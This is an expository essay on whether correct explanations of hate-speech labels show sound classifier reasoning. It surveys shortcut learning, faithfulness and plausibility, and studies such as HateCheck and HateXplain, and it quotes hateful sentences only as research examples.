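# Whether a Correct Explanation of a Hate-Speech Label Shows That the Classifier Reasoned Correctly

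## Labels, explanations and the reasons behind them

A hate-speech classifier is a program that reads a post and gives it a label, such as hateful or not hateful. Large language models now do much of this work, and unlike most earlier classifiers, they can also explain a label in a sentence or two. These explanations often match the ones that human annotators write for the same posts. But a match does not clearly show that the model reached its label for the reason it gives, as one short post can illustrate.

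*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) discusses the sentence "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women." The sentence contains no insult, but most listeners take it to mean that women candidates are less qualified. This unstated claim about a group makes the sentence demeaning, and it is called the implied statement when written out in plain words.

To label the post hateful for that reason, a model has to identify women as the group in question. It also has to extract the presupposition that hiring more women would mean lowering standards, and infer from it the claim that women don't meet the current standards. Then it has to classify that claim as a degrading generalisation about a group, although it could pass for a remark about hiring policy.

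A model can reach the same label in other ways. It may use a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label but isn't a reason for it. For example, posts that mention women and hiring may be hateful more often than average in the training data. A model may also have absorbed the common belief that women are less competent at work and apply it to any post about women and jobs, without deriving it from the post itself (an internalised stereotype). It may also have memorised the example, since the hiring sentence appears next to its implied statement in the abstract of a well-known paper, and current models have very likely been trained on the two together. In any of these cases, the model could still write "the post implies that women are less qualified". *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) describes a similar mismatch between what a model says and what it does, in which a model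 rejects the idea that men make better leaders when asked, but then favours male candidates for leadership roles.

### Explicit and implicit hate speech

The hiring post is implicit hate speech because it attacks a group through what it implies, without slurs or open insults. Explicit hate speech is openly hostile. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language* (2025) gives a mild example of each. "You are worthless and don't deserve to be here" is explicit abuse, while "Someone of your background must find this task challenging" only insinuates that the person is inferior. *Understanding Abuse* (2017) had already sorted abusive language by how explicit it is and by whether it targets one person or a whole group.

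In an explicit post, a slur aimed at a group is easy to detect and is also most of the reason the post is hateful, so a classifier that reacts to the slur alone is often right for nearly the right reason. An implicit post has no such cue, so the classifier must either work out the implied statement or find some other feature that happens to go with the label. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) reports that methods using large language models have improved detection of complex cases, partly by having the model name the target and write an explanation, but that these methods are still prone to hallucination (invented content).

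### What people write down as reasons

Explanations of a label take two main forms. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets, distinguishes highlights, which are parts of the input that explain a prediction, from free-text explanations, which can use any words. Highlights suit explicit posts. The hiring post only implies that women are less qualified, so an annotator can highlight "lower our standards" and "women" but needs a free-text explanation to state the claim itself.

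This research often uses two datasets of human-written implied statements. The first is the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which Sap and colleagues built from 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites such as Stormfront. Three crowdworkers judged each post. Workers who found a post potentially offensive named the group it targeted, if any, and wrote two to four stereotypes it invoked, in a simple pattern such as "women are" plus an adjective. The label is "offensive", though later work often treats it as "hateful". Workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a post was offensive, and 82% of them were white, so the reference explanations reflect what a particular set of readers saw.

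In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) looked for implicit hate in 4.7 million tweets from the timelines of US hate groups, posted from 2015 to 2017. They filtered out tweets with explicit keywords, and annotators sorted the rest into explicit hate, implicit hate and no hate. Trained assistants then assigned the implicit tweets to six categories: white grievance, incitement to violence, inferiority, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and threats. After the team added examples of the rarer categories, the dataset held 22,584 tweets, of which 6,346 were implicitly hateful. Two annotators wrote a target group and an implied statement for each implicitly hateful tweet. Only 3.2% of the hateful tweets contain profanity, against about 70% in an earlier dataset collected by searching for terms from a hate lexicon.

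In both datasets, it is fairly easy for an explanation to match the reference. An implied statement is a group plus a short predicate, and the same statements recur. The Social Bias Inference Corpus has 87,942 distinct combinations of post, group and implication but only 34,333 distinct pairs of group and implication, so each pair applies to between two and three posts on average. A model that knows the stock stereotypes about a group will sometimes produce the right one from the group's name alone.

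Implied statements also leave out the reasoning that leads to them. *HARE* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pun on dark humour and cotton picking, for which the implied statement in the corpus is that Black people are slaves. To infer this from the pun, a reader must know that "dark" stands for Black people and that cotton picking refers to slavery. The annotation records neither step, and a model can produce the same statement without having made either inference.

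Early models could often label a post correctly without being able to generate the reason. Sap and colleagues fine-tuned GPT and GPT-2, which reached an F1 score of about 80% on whether a post was offensive. (F1 combines recall, the share of offensive posts that the classifier catches, with precision, the share of flagged posts that are offensive.) The same models were poor at spelling out what the post implied. This shows, at the very least, that labelling and explaining are separate skills.

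### True of the post, plausible, faithful

People who call an explanation good may mean that it is true, plausible or faithful. A true explanation describes the post correctly, as in the claim that the hiring sentence implies something about women's qualifications. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility by how convincing an explanation is to people. A faithful explanation accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction.

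An explanation can have any of these properties and lack the others. Latent Hatred includes a sarcastic tweet about the "horrors" of Disney having to hire Americans. ElSherief and colleagues read it as an attack on non-white workers because of the hate group it came from. That reading may well be true, but it could seem far-fetched to someone who has never heard of the group. "The post contains the words *hire* and *women*" would be a faithful explanation from a classifier that relies on those words, but it would convince nobody. Plausible explanations that aren't faithful are more troublesome. Jacovi and Goldberg describe how easily they can arise when a separate component, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces text to accompany the model's decisions. The text will read well, but there is no guarantee that it reflects how the model decided.

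They advise keeping human judgment out of tests of faithfulness altogether. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Explanations that people wrote in advance do not help, since they record what the model *should* have relied on. Ratings do not help either. For *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators scored model-written explanations on a five-point scale by how well each one captured why a text is hate speech. Annotators can judge that by reading the text and the explanation, without knowing anything about how the model works.

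An explanation can help users predict whether a label is correct without showing how the classifier produced it. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users quickly learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights never reflect what drove the answer. There is some evidence of a similar link between explanations and correctness in real systems. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) tested GPT-3 and its successors on question answering and textual inference, and found that explanations that contradicted the input usually came with wrong answers.

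Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies what the model did, so a critic can always find a case where the two differ. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs.

### Having a reason and using it

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, discuss a closely related problem. In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, Turri imagines two jurors who hear the same strong evidence at a trial and correctly conclude that the defendant is guilty. The first believes it because of the evidence, and the second because the defendant looks suspicious. The second juror has excellent reasons for her belief and could recite them if asked, but they are not why she holds it, and Turri denies that she knows the defendant is guilty.

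The link she lacks is the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines it as holding between a reason and a belief when the person holds the belief for that reason. Philosophers dispute what this link consists in. On causal accounts, the reason must cause or sustain the belief in an appropriate way. Kevin McCain's version puts this in terms of interventions, so that, roughly, changing the reason would change the belief. On doxastic accounts, the link depends on whether the person considers the reason a good one. Bondy's *Epistemic basing relation* (2017) lists a further kind of account, which appeals to what people would say if asked to defend their beliefs.

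If basing a label on a reason were just citing that reason when asked, a correct explanation would almost settle whether the classifier reasoned correctly. It settles very little on a causal account, where the reason must have helped produce the label. The causal account fits the worry about shortcuts better, because people want to know how the classifier will label the next post, and that depends on which features affect its labels. This doesn't require the classifier to have beliefs, only that something caused the label, which the explanation may or may not mention.

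In an example from Keith Lehrer, a superstitious lawyer believes that his client is innocent of a murder because the cards indicate it. He later works out a complicated argument for the client's innocence and recognises that it is correct, but only his faith in the cards keeps him convinced. Lehrer thought that the argument could still give him knowledge. Alvin Goldman found that unconvincing, since only the cards sustain the belief. Whoever is right about knowledge, the lawyer's explanation in court would be true, sincere and well argued, but a listener who took it for the cause of his belief would be mistaken.

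Turri describes another juror who relies on the evidence, but only because she read in tea leaves that it is strong. Likewise, a classifier might derive the hiring post's implied statement and use it, but connect it to the label by a bad rule, such as that any general claim about women is hateful. Stephen Toulmin called this kind of connecting rule a warrant. Reasoning correctly also requires a good warrant, which an implied statement does not contain.

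### When label and explanation disagree

An explanation may be right or wrong about the post, and so may the label. That gives four combinations.

| Label | Explanation | Possible causes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Sound reasoning, or a shortcut with a well-informed explanation added | Which of the two produced the label |
| Right | Wrong | A shortcut, or sound reasoning with a poor explanation added | Whether the fault lies in the labelling or only in the explaining |
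| Wrong | Right | The model can state the implied claim but its label does not depend on it, or the reference label is a mistake | Whether the model would use the claim on other posts |
| Wrong | Wrong | A misreading of the post, or a shortcut with an explanation to fit | Whether the misreading caused the label |

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026) gave 500 memes to four older models that handle both images and text. They reported two cases in which a model gave the right label but a wrong explanation. GPT-4o mini correctly labelled a racist meme hateful but objected to its harmless stock format and ignored the phrase that made it racist. LLaVA-7B correctly labelled a misogynistic meme hateful but cited a phrase that does not appear in it. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the models decided on the wrong grounds. That is a reasonable guess, particularly for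 the made-up phrase, but it assumes that the explanations were faithful to how the models decided. A model could also have reacted to the hateful phrase and then explained its label badly.

Whether an explanation is wrong can also be unclear. Yang and colleagues show one that GPT-3.5 wrote for a joke linking white people's pets to slavery. Human annotators marked Black people as the target. The explanation mentions slavery but treats a stereotype about white people as the problem. Judged against the annotations, it has the wrong target, but Yang and colleagues count it as a success and say it picks up hostility towards both groups.

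Right explanations with wrong labels are rare, since models mostly write text that agrees with the label they give. *SMARTER* (2025), which presents a method for training models to label and explain posts, used GPT-4o-mini to check whether explanations supported the predicted label on three datasets. More than 96% did, and between 0.4% and 3.6% contradicted it outright. Some apparent cases are due to the reference labels. *HateXScore* (2026) cites a post in Latent Hatred that declares hatred of white people but is labelled "non-hateful", probably by oversight. A model that labelled it hateful and gave a sound explanation would be scored as wrong.

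When both the label and the explanation are wrong, the explanation may be more informative than in any other case. All four models that Chowdhury and colleagues tested labelled a meme mocking a child with cancer as non-hateful, and their explanations described it as a harmless joke. The models may well have interpreted the meme that way, in which case the explanations were faithful.

### How much a correct explanation counts for

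The remaining combination, a right label with a right explanation, is the hard case because both sound reasoning and a shortcut can produce it. Under the law of likelihood, a standard principle in the theory of evidence, evidence supports one hypothesis over a rival if and only if it is more probable under the first than under the second, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*). So a correct explanation supports the hypothesis that the classifier reasoned correctly only to the extent that a classifier using shortcuts would have been less likely to give it.

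In symbols, with E for a correct explanation of a correctly labelled post:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid E)}{P(\text{shortcut} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{shortcut})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{sound})}{P(E \mid \text{shortcut})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier is equally likely to have reasoned soundly or used a shortcut before we see its explanation, and that a sound classifier gives a correct explanation 90% of the time. The probability that a correct explanation came from a sound classifier then depends only on how often a shortcut classifier also gives one.

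| Shortcut classifier explains correctly (invented) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of sound reasoning after a correct explanation | After an incorrect one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 1.125 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.11 |

At 80%, the correct explanation raises the probability of sound reasoning only from 0.50 to 0.53, but at 20% it is real evidence. Even with the 20% rate, someone who starts with a probability of 0.20 that the reasoning is sound ends up at only about 0.53.

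The true figure for language models may well be high. To create training data, *SMARTER* had models write an explanation for every label a post could have, correct or not. With three possible labels, 100 posts yield 300 explanations, 200 of them for a wrong label. A model that can do this needs only the right label, from whatever source, and some knowledge of common stereotypes to produce a decent explanation. But the procedure does not measure how often such an explanation would be correct.

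More correct explanations may add little evidence because they are unlikely to be independent. If ten were independent, even the weak ratio of 1.125 would compound to about 3.2 and raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.76. But if ten posts all rely on the stereotype that women are less competent, a model that has learned the stereotype will explain all ten correctly whether or not its labels depend on it.

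Classifiers can use different kinds of shortcuts. One may react to single words, another to the name of a group, and a third to a stereotype learned in training, and each would give correct explanations at a different rate. Likelihoodist statisticians, who want evidence to rest only on objective probabilities, would refuse to assign a single rate of correct explanations to the mixed hypothesis that a classifier uses some shortcut. In practice, researchers have to measure the rate by testing particular classifiers with a particular shortcut in mind.

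## Classifiers that relied on word cues and group names

The simplest shortcut is to rely on a single word. Before large language models took over the task, researchers found word shortcuts in many hate-speech classifiers. Most of these classifiers were small neural networks trained on tens of thousands of labelled posts, and they gave labels without explanations, so the findings can't show how often a classifier that uses a shortcut explains its labels correctly. The findings do help estimate how likely a classifier is to use a shortcut before anyone has seen its explanations, and they show that a good test score does little to lower that probability.

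### Group names

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human raters had labelled each comment toxic (rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion) or non-toxic. Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

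The cause lay in the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that rate holds for the training data too, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{"gay"}) = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

More than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with about one in ten comments overall. The classifier could reduce its errors by treating the word as a sign of toxicity, and the data contained too few harmless uses to correct this.

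Dixon and colleagues then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, almost all non-toxic, to even out how often the affected group names appeared in toxic and non-toxic text. They gave a control classifier 4,620 random passages instead. They tested both classifiers on 77,000 sentences made from templates such as "I am [group]" and "I hate all [group]". For each group name, they took the difference between its false positive rate (the share of non-toxic sentences labeled toxic) and the overall rate, then added up the differences. The total fell from 74.13 to 52.94 with the targeted passages and rose slightly, to 77.72, with the random ones.

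The change barely affected the classifier's performance on ordinary comments it had not seen in training. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, was 0.960 before the change and 0.959 after. This is expected, because a word that is associated with toxicity in the training data is also associated with it in test data from the same source.

### Dialect

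The raters of the Wikipedia data may have labelled every comment containing "gay" correctly, but some labels on text in dialect are doubtful. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, give an example from Perspective, a moderation tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, a score of 95%.

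"The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection" (Sap et al., 2019) used the vocabulary of tweets in two widely used datasets to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. In the smaller dataset, of 24,783 tweets, this estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". In the larger one, of 99,996 tweets, it had a correlation of 0.36 with "abusive". The smaller dataset also has a separate label for hate speech, which hardly correlated with the dialect estimate (−0.06), so the bias there concerns what annotators found offensive more than what they found hateful.

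A classifier trained on the smaller dataset was 91.4% accurate overall and 94.3% accurate on tweets in African American English. But it labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Its accuracy on African American English could still be high because annotators had labelled most of the tweets in that dialect offensive, so a classifier that labelled nearly all of them offensive would be right about most of them.

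To check the labels, Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets again. Some workers were shown the tweet's likely dialect and told to consider what it suggested about the author. On a scale from 0 to 1 for whether a tweet could offend anyone, they gave tweets in African American English an average of 0.44, compared with 0.55 among workers who saw only the text. Some of the original labels therefore probably reflect unfamiliarity with the dialect, and a classifier scores higher on a test set with such labels if it repeats the annotators' mistakes. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found a similar bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

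### Reducing the weight of group names

An obvious remedy is to delete group names from every post. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, compared this with a subtler method. They fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, by training it further on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. They picked 25 group words that a simpler classifier had weighted heavily. They tested BERT on new Gab posts and on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained these words but no hate speech outside quotations.

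The subtler method builds on a masking test, which removes a word from a post and measures how far the classifier's score for "hate" moves. Averaging over many versions of the post with different neighbouring words gives the importance of the word by itself, φ(w). During training, the team added a penalty to the usual error L′ for every group name in a post:

$$L = L' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} [\phi(w)]^2$$

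Here x is the post, S is the list of group names and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty increases the training loss whenever a group name changes the score on its own, but the classifier can still use the name in combination with the words around it.

| Classifier | F1 on Gab posts (%) | Accuracy on news articles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Group names deleted | 63.4 | 89.8 |
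| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 66.7 | 90.1 |

Plain BERT labelled about 22% of the news articles hateful. Deleting the group names cut this to about 10%, but recall on Gab fell from 66.8% to 60.1%, so the names had carried some useful information. The strong penalty did as well on the news articles and reduced performance on Gab less. The slightly higher F1 under the weak penalty is within the variation between training runs. With the penalty, "Muslim" dropped 1,855 places in the ranking of words by importance, while the top-ranked slur kept its place. Words common in dehumanising language, such as "infection" and "poisoned", moved up.

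Both remedies need a list of group names drawn up in advance, so they would not correct a shortcut that nobody had thought to look for.

### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) designed *HateCheck* to test for many weaknesses at once. They chose 29 functions, each the ability to label one kind of sentence correctly, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Eighteen functions cover hateful sentences, such as threats or insults with slurs. The other eleven cover harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones, such as "No [group] deserves to die" or a reply that quotes an insult in order to condemn it.

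The team generated most of the sentences from templates, filling in seven groups in turn, and wrote the rest by hand. Five annotators checked each sentence. The team dropped sentences that too few annotators agreed on, along with others from the same templates, which left 3,728 test cases.

They tested two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja, and two BERT classifiers, each fine-tuned on one of the Twitter datasets that Sap and colleagues had examined. Both BERT classifiers had achieved a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful posts) just above 70 on held-out tweets, and BERT was close to the best available at the time. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each classifier labelled correctly.

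| Kind of sentence | Correct label | BERT, smaller dataset | BERT, larger dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hostility ("I hate [group]") | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Implicit derogation | Hateful | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Non-hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Non-hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
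| Neutral statement naming a group | Non-hateful | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Reclaimed slur | Non-hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |

The BERT classifiers and Perspective did well on open hostility but far worse than chance on non-hateful sentences that negate a hateful phrase. They seem to have relied on the hateful phrase without accounting for the words that reversed its meaning. SiftNinja scored 96.2% on these negated sentences, but it labelled nearly everything non-hateful and caught only 9% of the hateful sentences, so its high score is little evidence that it handled negation correctly.

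The templates also allow a comparison between groups. The BERT classifier trained on the smaller dataset labeled 34.9% of the template sentences correctly when they were about women, and 69% to 74% when the same sentences were about any other group. "I hate [group]" is hateful for the same reason whichever group it names, so something other than that reason must have affected the label. A 2026 audit builds on these sentences.

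Röttger and colleagues warn that although failing a functional test reveals a weakness, passing it shows only that the classifier doesn't have that particular weakness. A classifier could pass all 29 tests and still rely on a shortcut that the test sentences don't cover.

### Learned stereotypes

An internalised stereotype about women could affect the label of a post that describes women without naming them, whereas a word cue could not. Most studies find the relevant posts by searching for group names, so the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

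In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) tried to trace stereotypes from annotators through datasets to classifiers. They used a social psychology theory in which stereotypes vary along two dimensions, warmth and competence.

In their first study, 857 American adults rated eight groups on warmth and competence, then labelled 56 Gab posts about those groups. The team had chosen posts on which trained annotators disagreed. For each extra point that participants gave a group on the eight-point competence scale, they labelled 3% more of the posts about it hateful. They also disagreed less with other participants about groups they considered competent. Warmth made no significant difference.

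The second study examined the labels in a large Gab dataset. It measured stereotypes through word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in text. A group counted as stereotypically competent if its name was close to words for competence in the embeddings. Trained annotators again disagreed less about posts that mentioned such groups, but this time the posts were *less* likely to be labeled hateful.

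That is the opposite of the first study's result, and Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues offer two explanations. The trained annotators may have been more alert to attacks on low-status groups. Or Gab users may attack those groups more often, in which case the labels could be accurate.

For the third study, the researchers repeatedly trained three kinds of classifier on 80% of the Gab posts and tested them on the rest. All three made more false positives on posts about groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. The BERT classifiers wrongly flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual" but only 3% of those that mentioned "Buddhist". False negatives followed no consistent pattern. BERT missed more attacks on groups stereotyped as incompetent, while RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, missed more attacks on groups stereotyped as competent.

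These results link stereotypes to errors, but they don't show that the classifiers applied a stereotype. If people on Gab mostly attack groups that society looks down on, a classifier that had learned only which group names tend to appear in hateful posts would produce much the same false positives.

Chen, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Human Explanations for Robust Hate Speech Detection*, tried to train a model to use the stereotype in the post. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa as an ordinary hate-speech classifier on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, where it reached 80.9% accuracy but proved fragile. Removing the single most influential word from each post lowered accuracy by 11.4 points, and putting a question word such as "why" at the start lowered it by 19.2.

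They then trained a second model on about 220,000 pairs of a post and a stereotype to decide whether the post expressed the stereotype, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it. Its accuracy was 87.6%, and the same changes lowered it by only 5.2 and 2.6 points. Inserting rare words typical of the opposite class lowered it by 11.3 points, compared with 38.4 for the ordinary classifier. However, some of these words, such as "issnowflake", are arguably insults and might change what a post means.

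The comparison is suggestive at best, since the two models do different tasks. The second model is given the stereotype and doesn't have to infer it. It may also have found shortcuts. For hateful posts, Chen and colleagues made the unrelated pairs by attaching a stereotype about a very different group, so the model would be able to identify many of them just by checking whether the post and the stereotype concern the same group. They made the contradictions by replacing one word with its opposite, which may also leave cues the model can use.

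Classifiers' accuracy also varies with how strongly a post expresses a stereotype. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, used test sentences that GPT-3.5 had written for most of HateCheck's functions. A separate language model scored how warm or cold and how competent or incompetent each sentence made the group look. They sorted the sentences into ten clusters and found that Perspective was more accurate on clusters with more extreme scores and least accurate where both scores were close to neutral. The other classifiers they tested showed a similar trend.

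The clusters include praise as well as attacks, so the finding is partly that strong statements are easier to label than mild ones. A strong statement usually contains strong words, so a classifier that relies only on those words will do well on it. The finding still suggests that classifiers will do worse on posts like the one about lowering standards to hire more women, which hints at incompetence without saying anything openly cold.

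### Commercial services in 2024

Much of this history concerns outdated models. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same problems remained in five commercial moderation services, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024, using four datasets.

All five services had trouble with implicit hate. Amazon's service missed 8.1% of the hateful posts in a dataset of long, mostly explicit comments, but 51.9% in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of implicit hate. Perspective missed 20.9% and 75.4%, respectively. OpenAI's service missed the fewest in ToxiGen, at 33.2%. The cut-off for calling a post hateful explains some of these misses. Perspective ranked the ToxiGen posts fairly well (AUC 0.83) but scored most of the hateful ones below the cut-off.

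The team also replaced the names of minority groups in sentences with those of the corresponding majority groups. Most minority names raised the score for hate, and "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's service showed the least bias. When the team estimated how much each word contributed to the false positives, words such as "gay", "jews" and "hindu" ranked near the top. For Google, 26 of the 50 most influential groups of words were names like these. But the team ran this analysis only on posts that the services had mislabelled, so it doesn't show whether the correct labels depended on the same words.

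Two authors also read a sample of 1,086 false negatives. Depending on the service, they attributed 8% to 15% of these errors to an unfamiliar term for the target group. A classifier that had learned group names would make this kind of error, which is harder to explain if the classifier recognised the group by description.

Hartmann and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot, and the services may well have changed since. Larger language models were already less prone to the cruder errors in 2024. Jin and colleagues tested models on harmless posts that expressed negative emotions, such as anger at discrimination. HateBERT, a version of BERT trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, labelled only 32% of them correctly, while the larger version of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier built on Meta's Llama model, labelled 94% correctly. The larger version's labels were also less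 affected by the name of the group than the smaller version's were. These results make simple word cues a less likely explanation for a modern model's correct labels, but they provide little evidence about subtler shortcuts.

### When a cue is also a reason

Some of these cues, however, can be good evidence of hate speech, as a slur in an explicit post usually is. Even group names carry information. Among the sentences that Hartmann and colleagues took from HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, annotators had labelled as hate speech 85% of those that contained a neutral name for a minority group.

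But that figure depends on where the posts came from. The same names in the *New York Times* are almost no evidence of hate, which is why plain BERT did so badly there. A slur used to degrade someone makes a post more hateful wherever it appears, but the name of a group does so only in combination with what the post says about the group. The name still matters, because "I can't stand immigrants" is hateful and HateCheck's "I really can't stand cauliflower" is not. The same word can therefore be a proper cue for one classifier and a shortcut for another, depending on how each combines it with the rest of the post.

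A classifier that treats a slur as evidence of hate should change its label when the speaker is reclaiming the word or quoting it to object. HateCheck's results for individual words suggest that the BERT classifiers did not do this. The one trained on the smaller dataset correctly labeled 89.5% of the reclaimed uses of one form of the n-word as non-hateful, but none of the reclaimed uses of "queer". The other got none of the n-word uses right and 73.3% of the "queer" uses. These figures are rough because there were only 15 to 19 sentences per word, but the classifiers seem to have given each word a fixed label regardless of how the speaker used it.

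The reverse test replaces the word but keeps the reason for the label, for instance by describing a group without naming it. The label should stay the same. The replacement must leave the attack intact, which is not always possible. In HateCheck's "You are just a [slur] to me", the slur is nearly the whole attack, so swapping it for a neutral name should make a good classifier less confident. On the original sentence, a classifier that follows a keyword rule would give the same label as one that responds to the insult's meaning, and an explanation citing the slur could be correct for both.

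## HateXplain: matching the words that people highlight

An explanation that cites a slur can be plausible without being faithful. Researchers often test for both properties on the dataset from *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020). A study of how readers judge explanations also took its posts from this dataset.

The dataset has 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab that matched words on lists of hateful and offensive terms. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and the majority decided the label. When the majority found a post hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that could justify that label. They highlighted an average of between five and six words per post, out of an average of about 23.

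The workers who highlighted a post had not always labelled it themselves, and they had to justify the majority's label even if they disagreed with it. So the highlights record what people consider good grounds for a label, which may differ from the reasons anyone chose it.

The three content words that workers highlighted most often in hateful posts, two slurs and "moslems", occur in 30% of all hateful posts. The top three for offensive posts occur in 47% of offensive posts. A classifier that reacts to a short list of words will therefore often pick the same words as the workers, so a match on this dataset is weak evidence that the classifier reasoned correctly.

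### Measuring match and dependence

Because the classifiers in this research don't write explanations, researchers extract highlighted words from them, usually in one of two ways. The first uses attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that control how much each word contributes to its summary of the post. The words with the highest weights count as highlighted. The second, LIME, deletes random words from the post many times and uses the changes in the classifier's output to estimate how much each word matters.

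Two measures of plausibility compare the model's words M with the human words H. The first starts from the overlap between the two sets, called intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M \cup H|}$$

An overlap above 0.5 counts as a match, and IoU-F1 is the F1 score calculated from these matches. If each post has one set of human words and one set of model words, it is simply the share of posts that match. Token-F1 gives credit for single words:

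$$P = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}, \qquad R = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{token-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Two measures of faithfulness use the masking test and don't need human highlights. Let p(x) be the classifier's confidence in its label for the whole post x.

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } M), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(M \text{ alone})$$

High comprehensiveness means that the classifier's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it means that confidence falls little when the classifier is given only those words. Mathew and colleagues used each model's top five words to calculate both scores.

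In the sentence "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", a person might highlight "lower", "our", "standards" and "women", while a model highlights "standards", "hire" and "women". They share two of the five words that either highlighted, so the IoU is 0.4 and the post doesn't match, although token-F1 is 0.57. If the model also highlights "lower", the IoU rises to 0.6 and the post matches. Small changes in the highlights can therefore change IoU-F1 a great deal.

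Suppose the model is 90% confident that the sentence is hateful. Its confidence falls to 30% without the four highlighted words and to 88% with those words alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency 0.02, so the explanation does well on all four measures. But a classifier could produce the same numbers if it had only learned that posts about women and hiring tend to be hateful. Masking can show only that the words affected the label, not how the classifier combined them. To test that, one would have to keep the words but change the claim, as in "to hire more women, we don't need to lower our standards", and see whether the label changes.

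Masking also leaves fragments such as "we shouldn't our to more", which are unlike anything in the training data. Some of the classifier's drop in confidence may come from the broken sentence rather than the missing words.

### Accurate labels, poor match

Mathew and colleagues found that their most accurate classifier did not produce the most plausible highlights. This classifier, a version of BERT trained on the human highlights as well as the labels, labelled 69.8% of posts correctly, but its IoU-F1 was only 0.120 with attention and 0.112 with LIME. A smaller recurrent network, also trained on the highlights, had the highest IoU-F1, 0.222, but an accuracy of 62.9%. In one antisemitic post, plain BERT picked out several of the words people had highlighted and still labelled the post offensive instead of hateful.

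The scores also depend on how researchers extract the highlights. Switching from attention to LIME raised their best classifier's comprehensiveness from 0.424 to 0.500 and lowered its sufficiency from 0.160 to 0.004, though the classifier and its labels stayed the same. A poor score can therefore mean that the extraction method missed the words that mattered. LIME has an advantage here because it chooses words by deleting them, and the test also works by deleting words.

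### Training a classifier to highlight the same words

Mathew and colleagues tried to train BERT to highlight the right words, but its highlights did not become more plausible. They averaged the annotators' highlights into a target weight for each word and penalised BERT when its attention differed from the target. IoU-F1 was 0.130 for plain BERT and 0.120 after this training.

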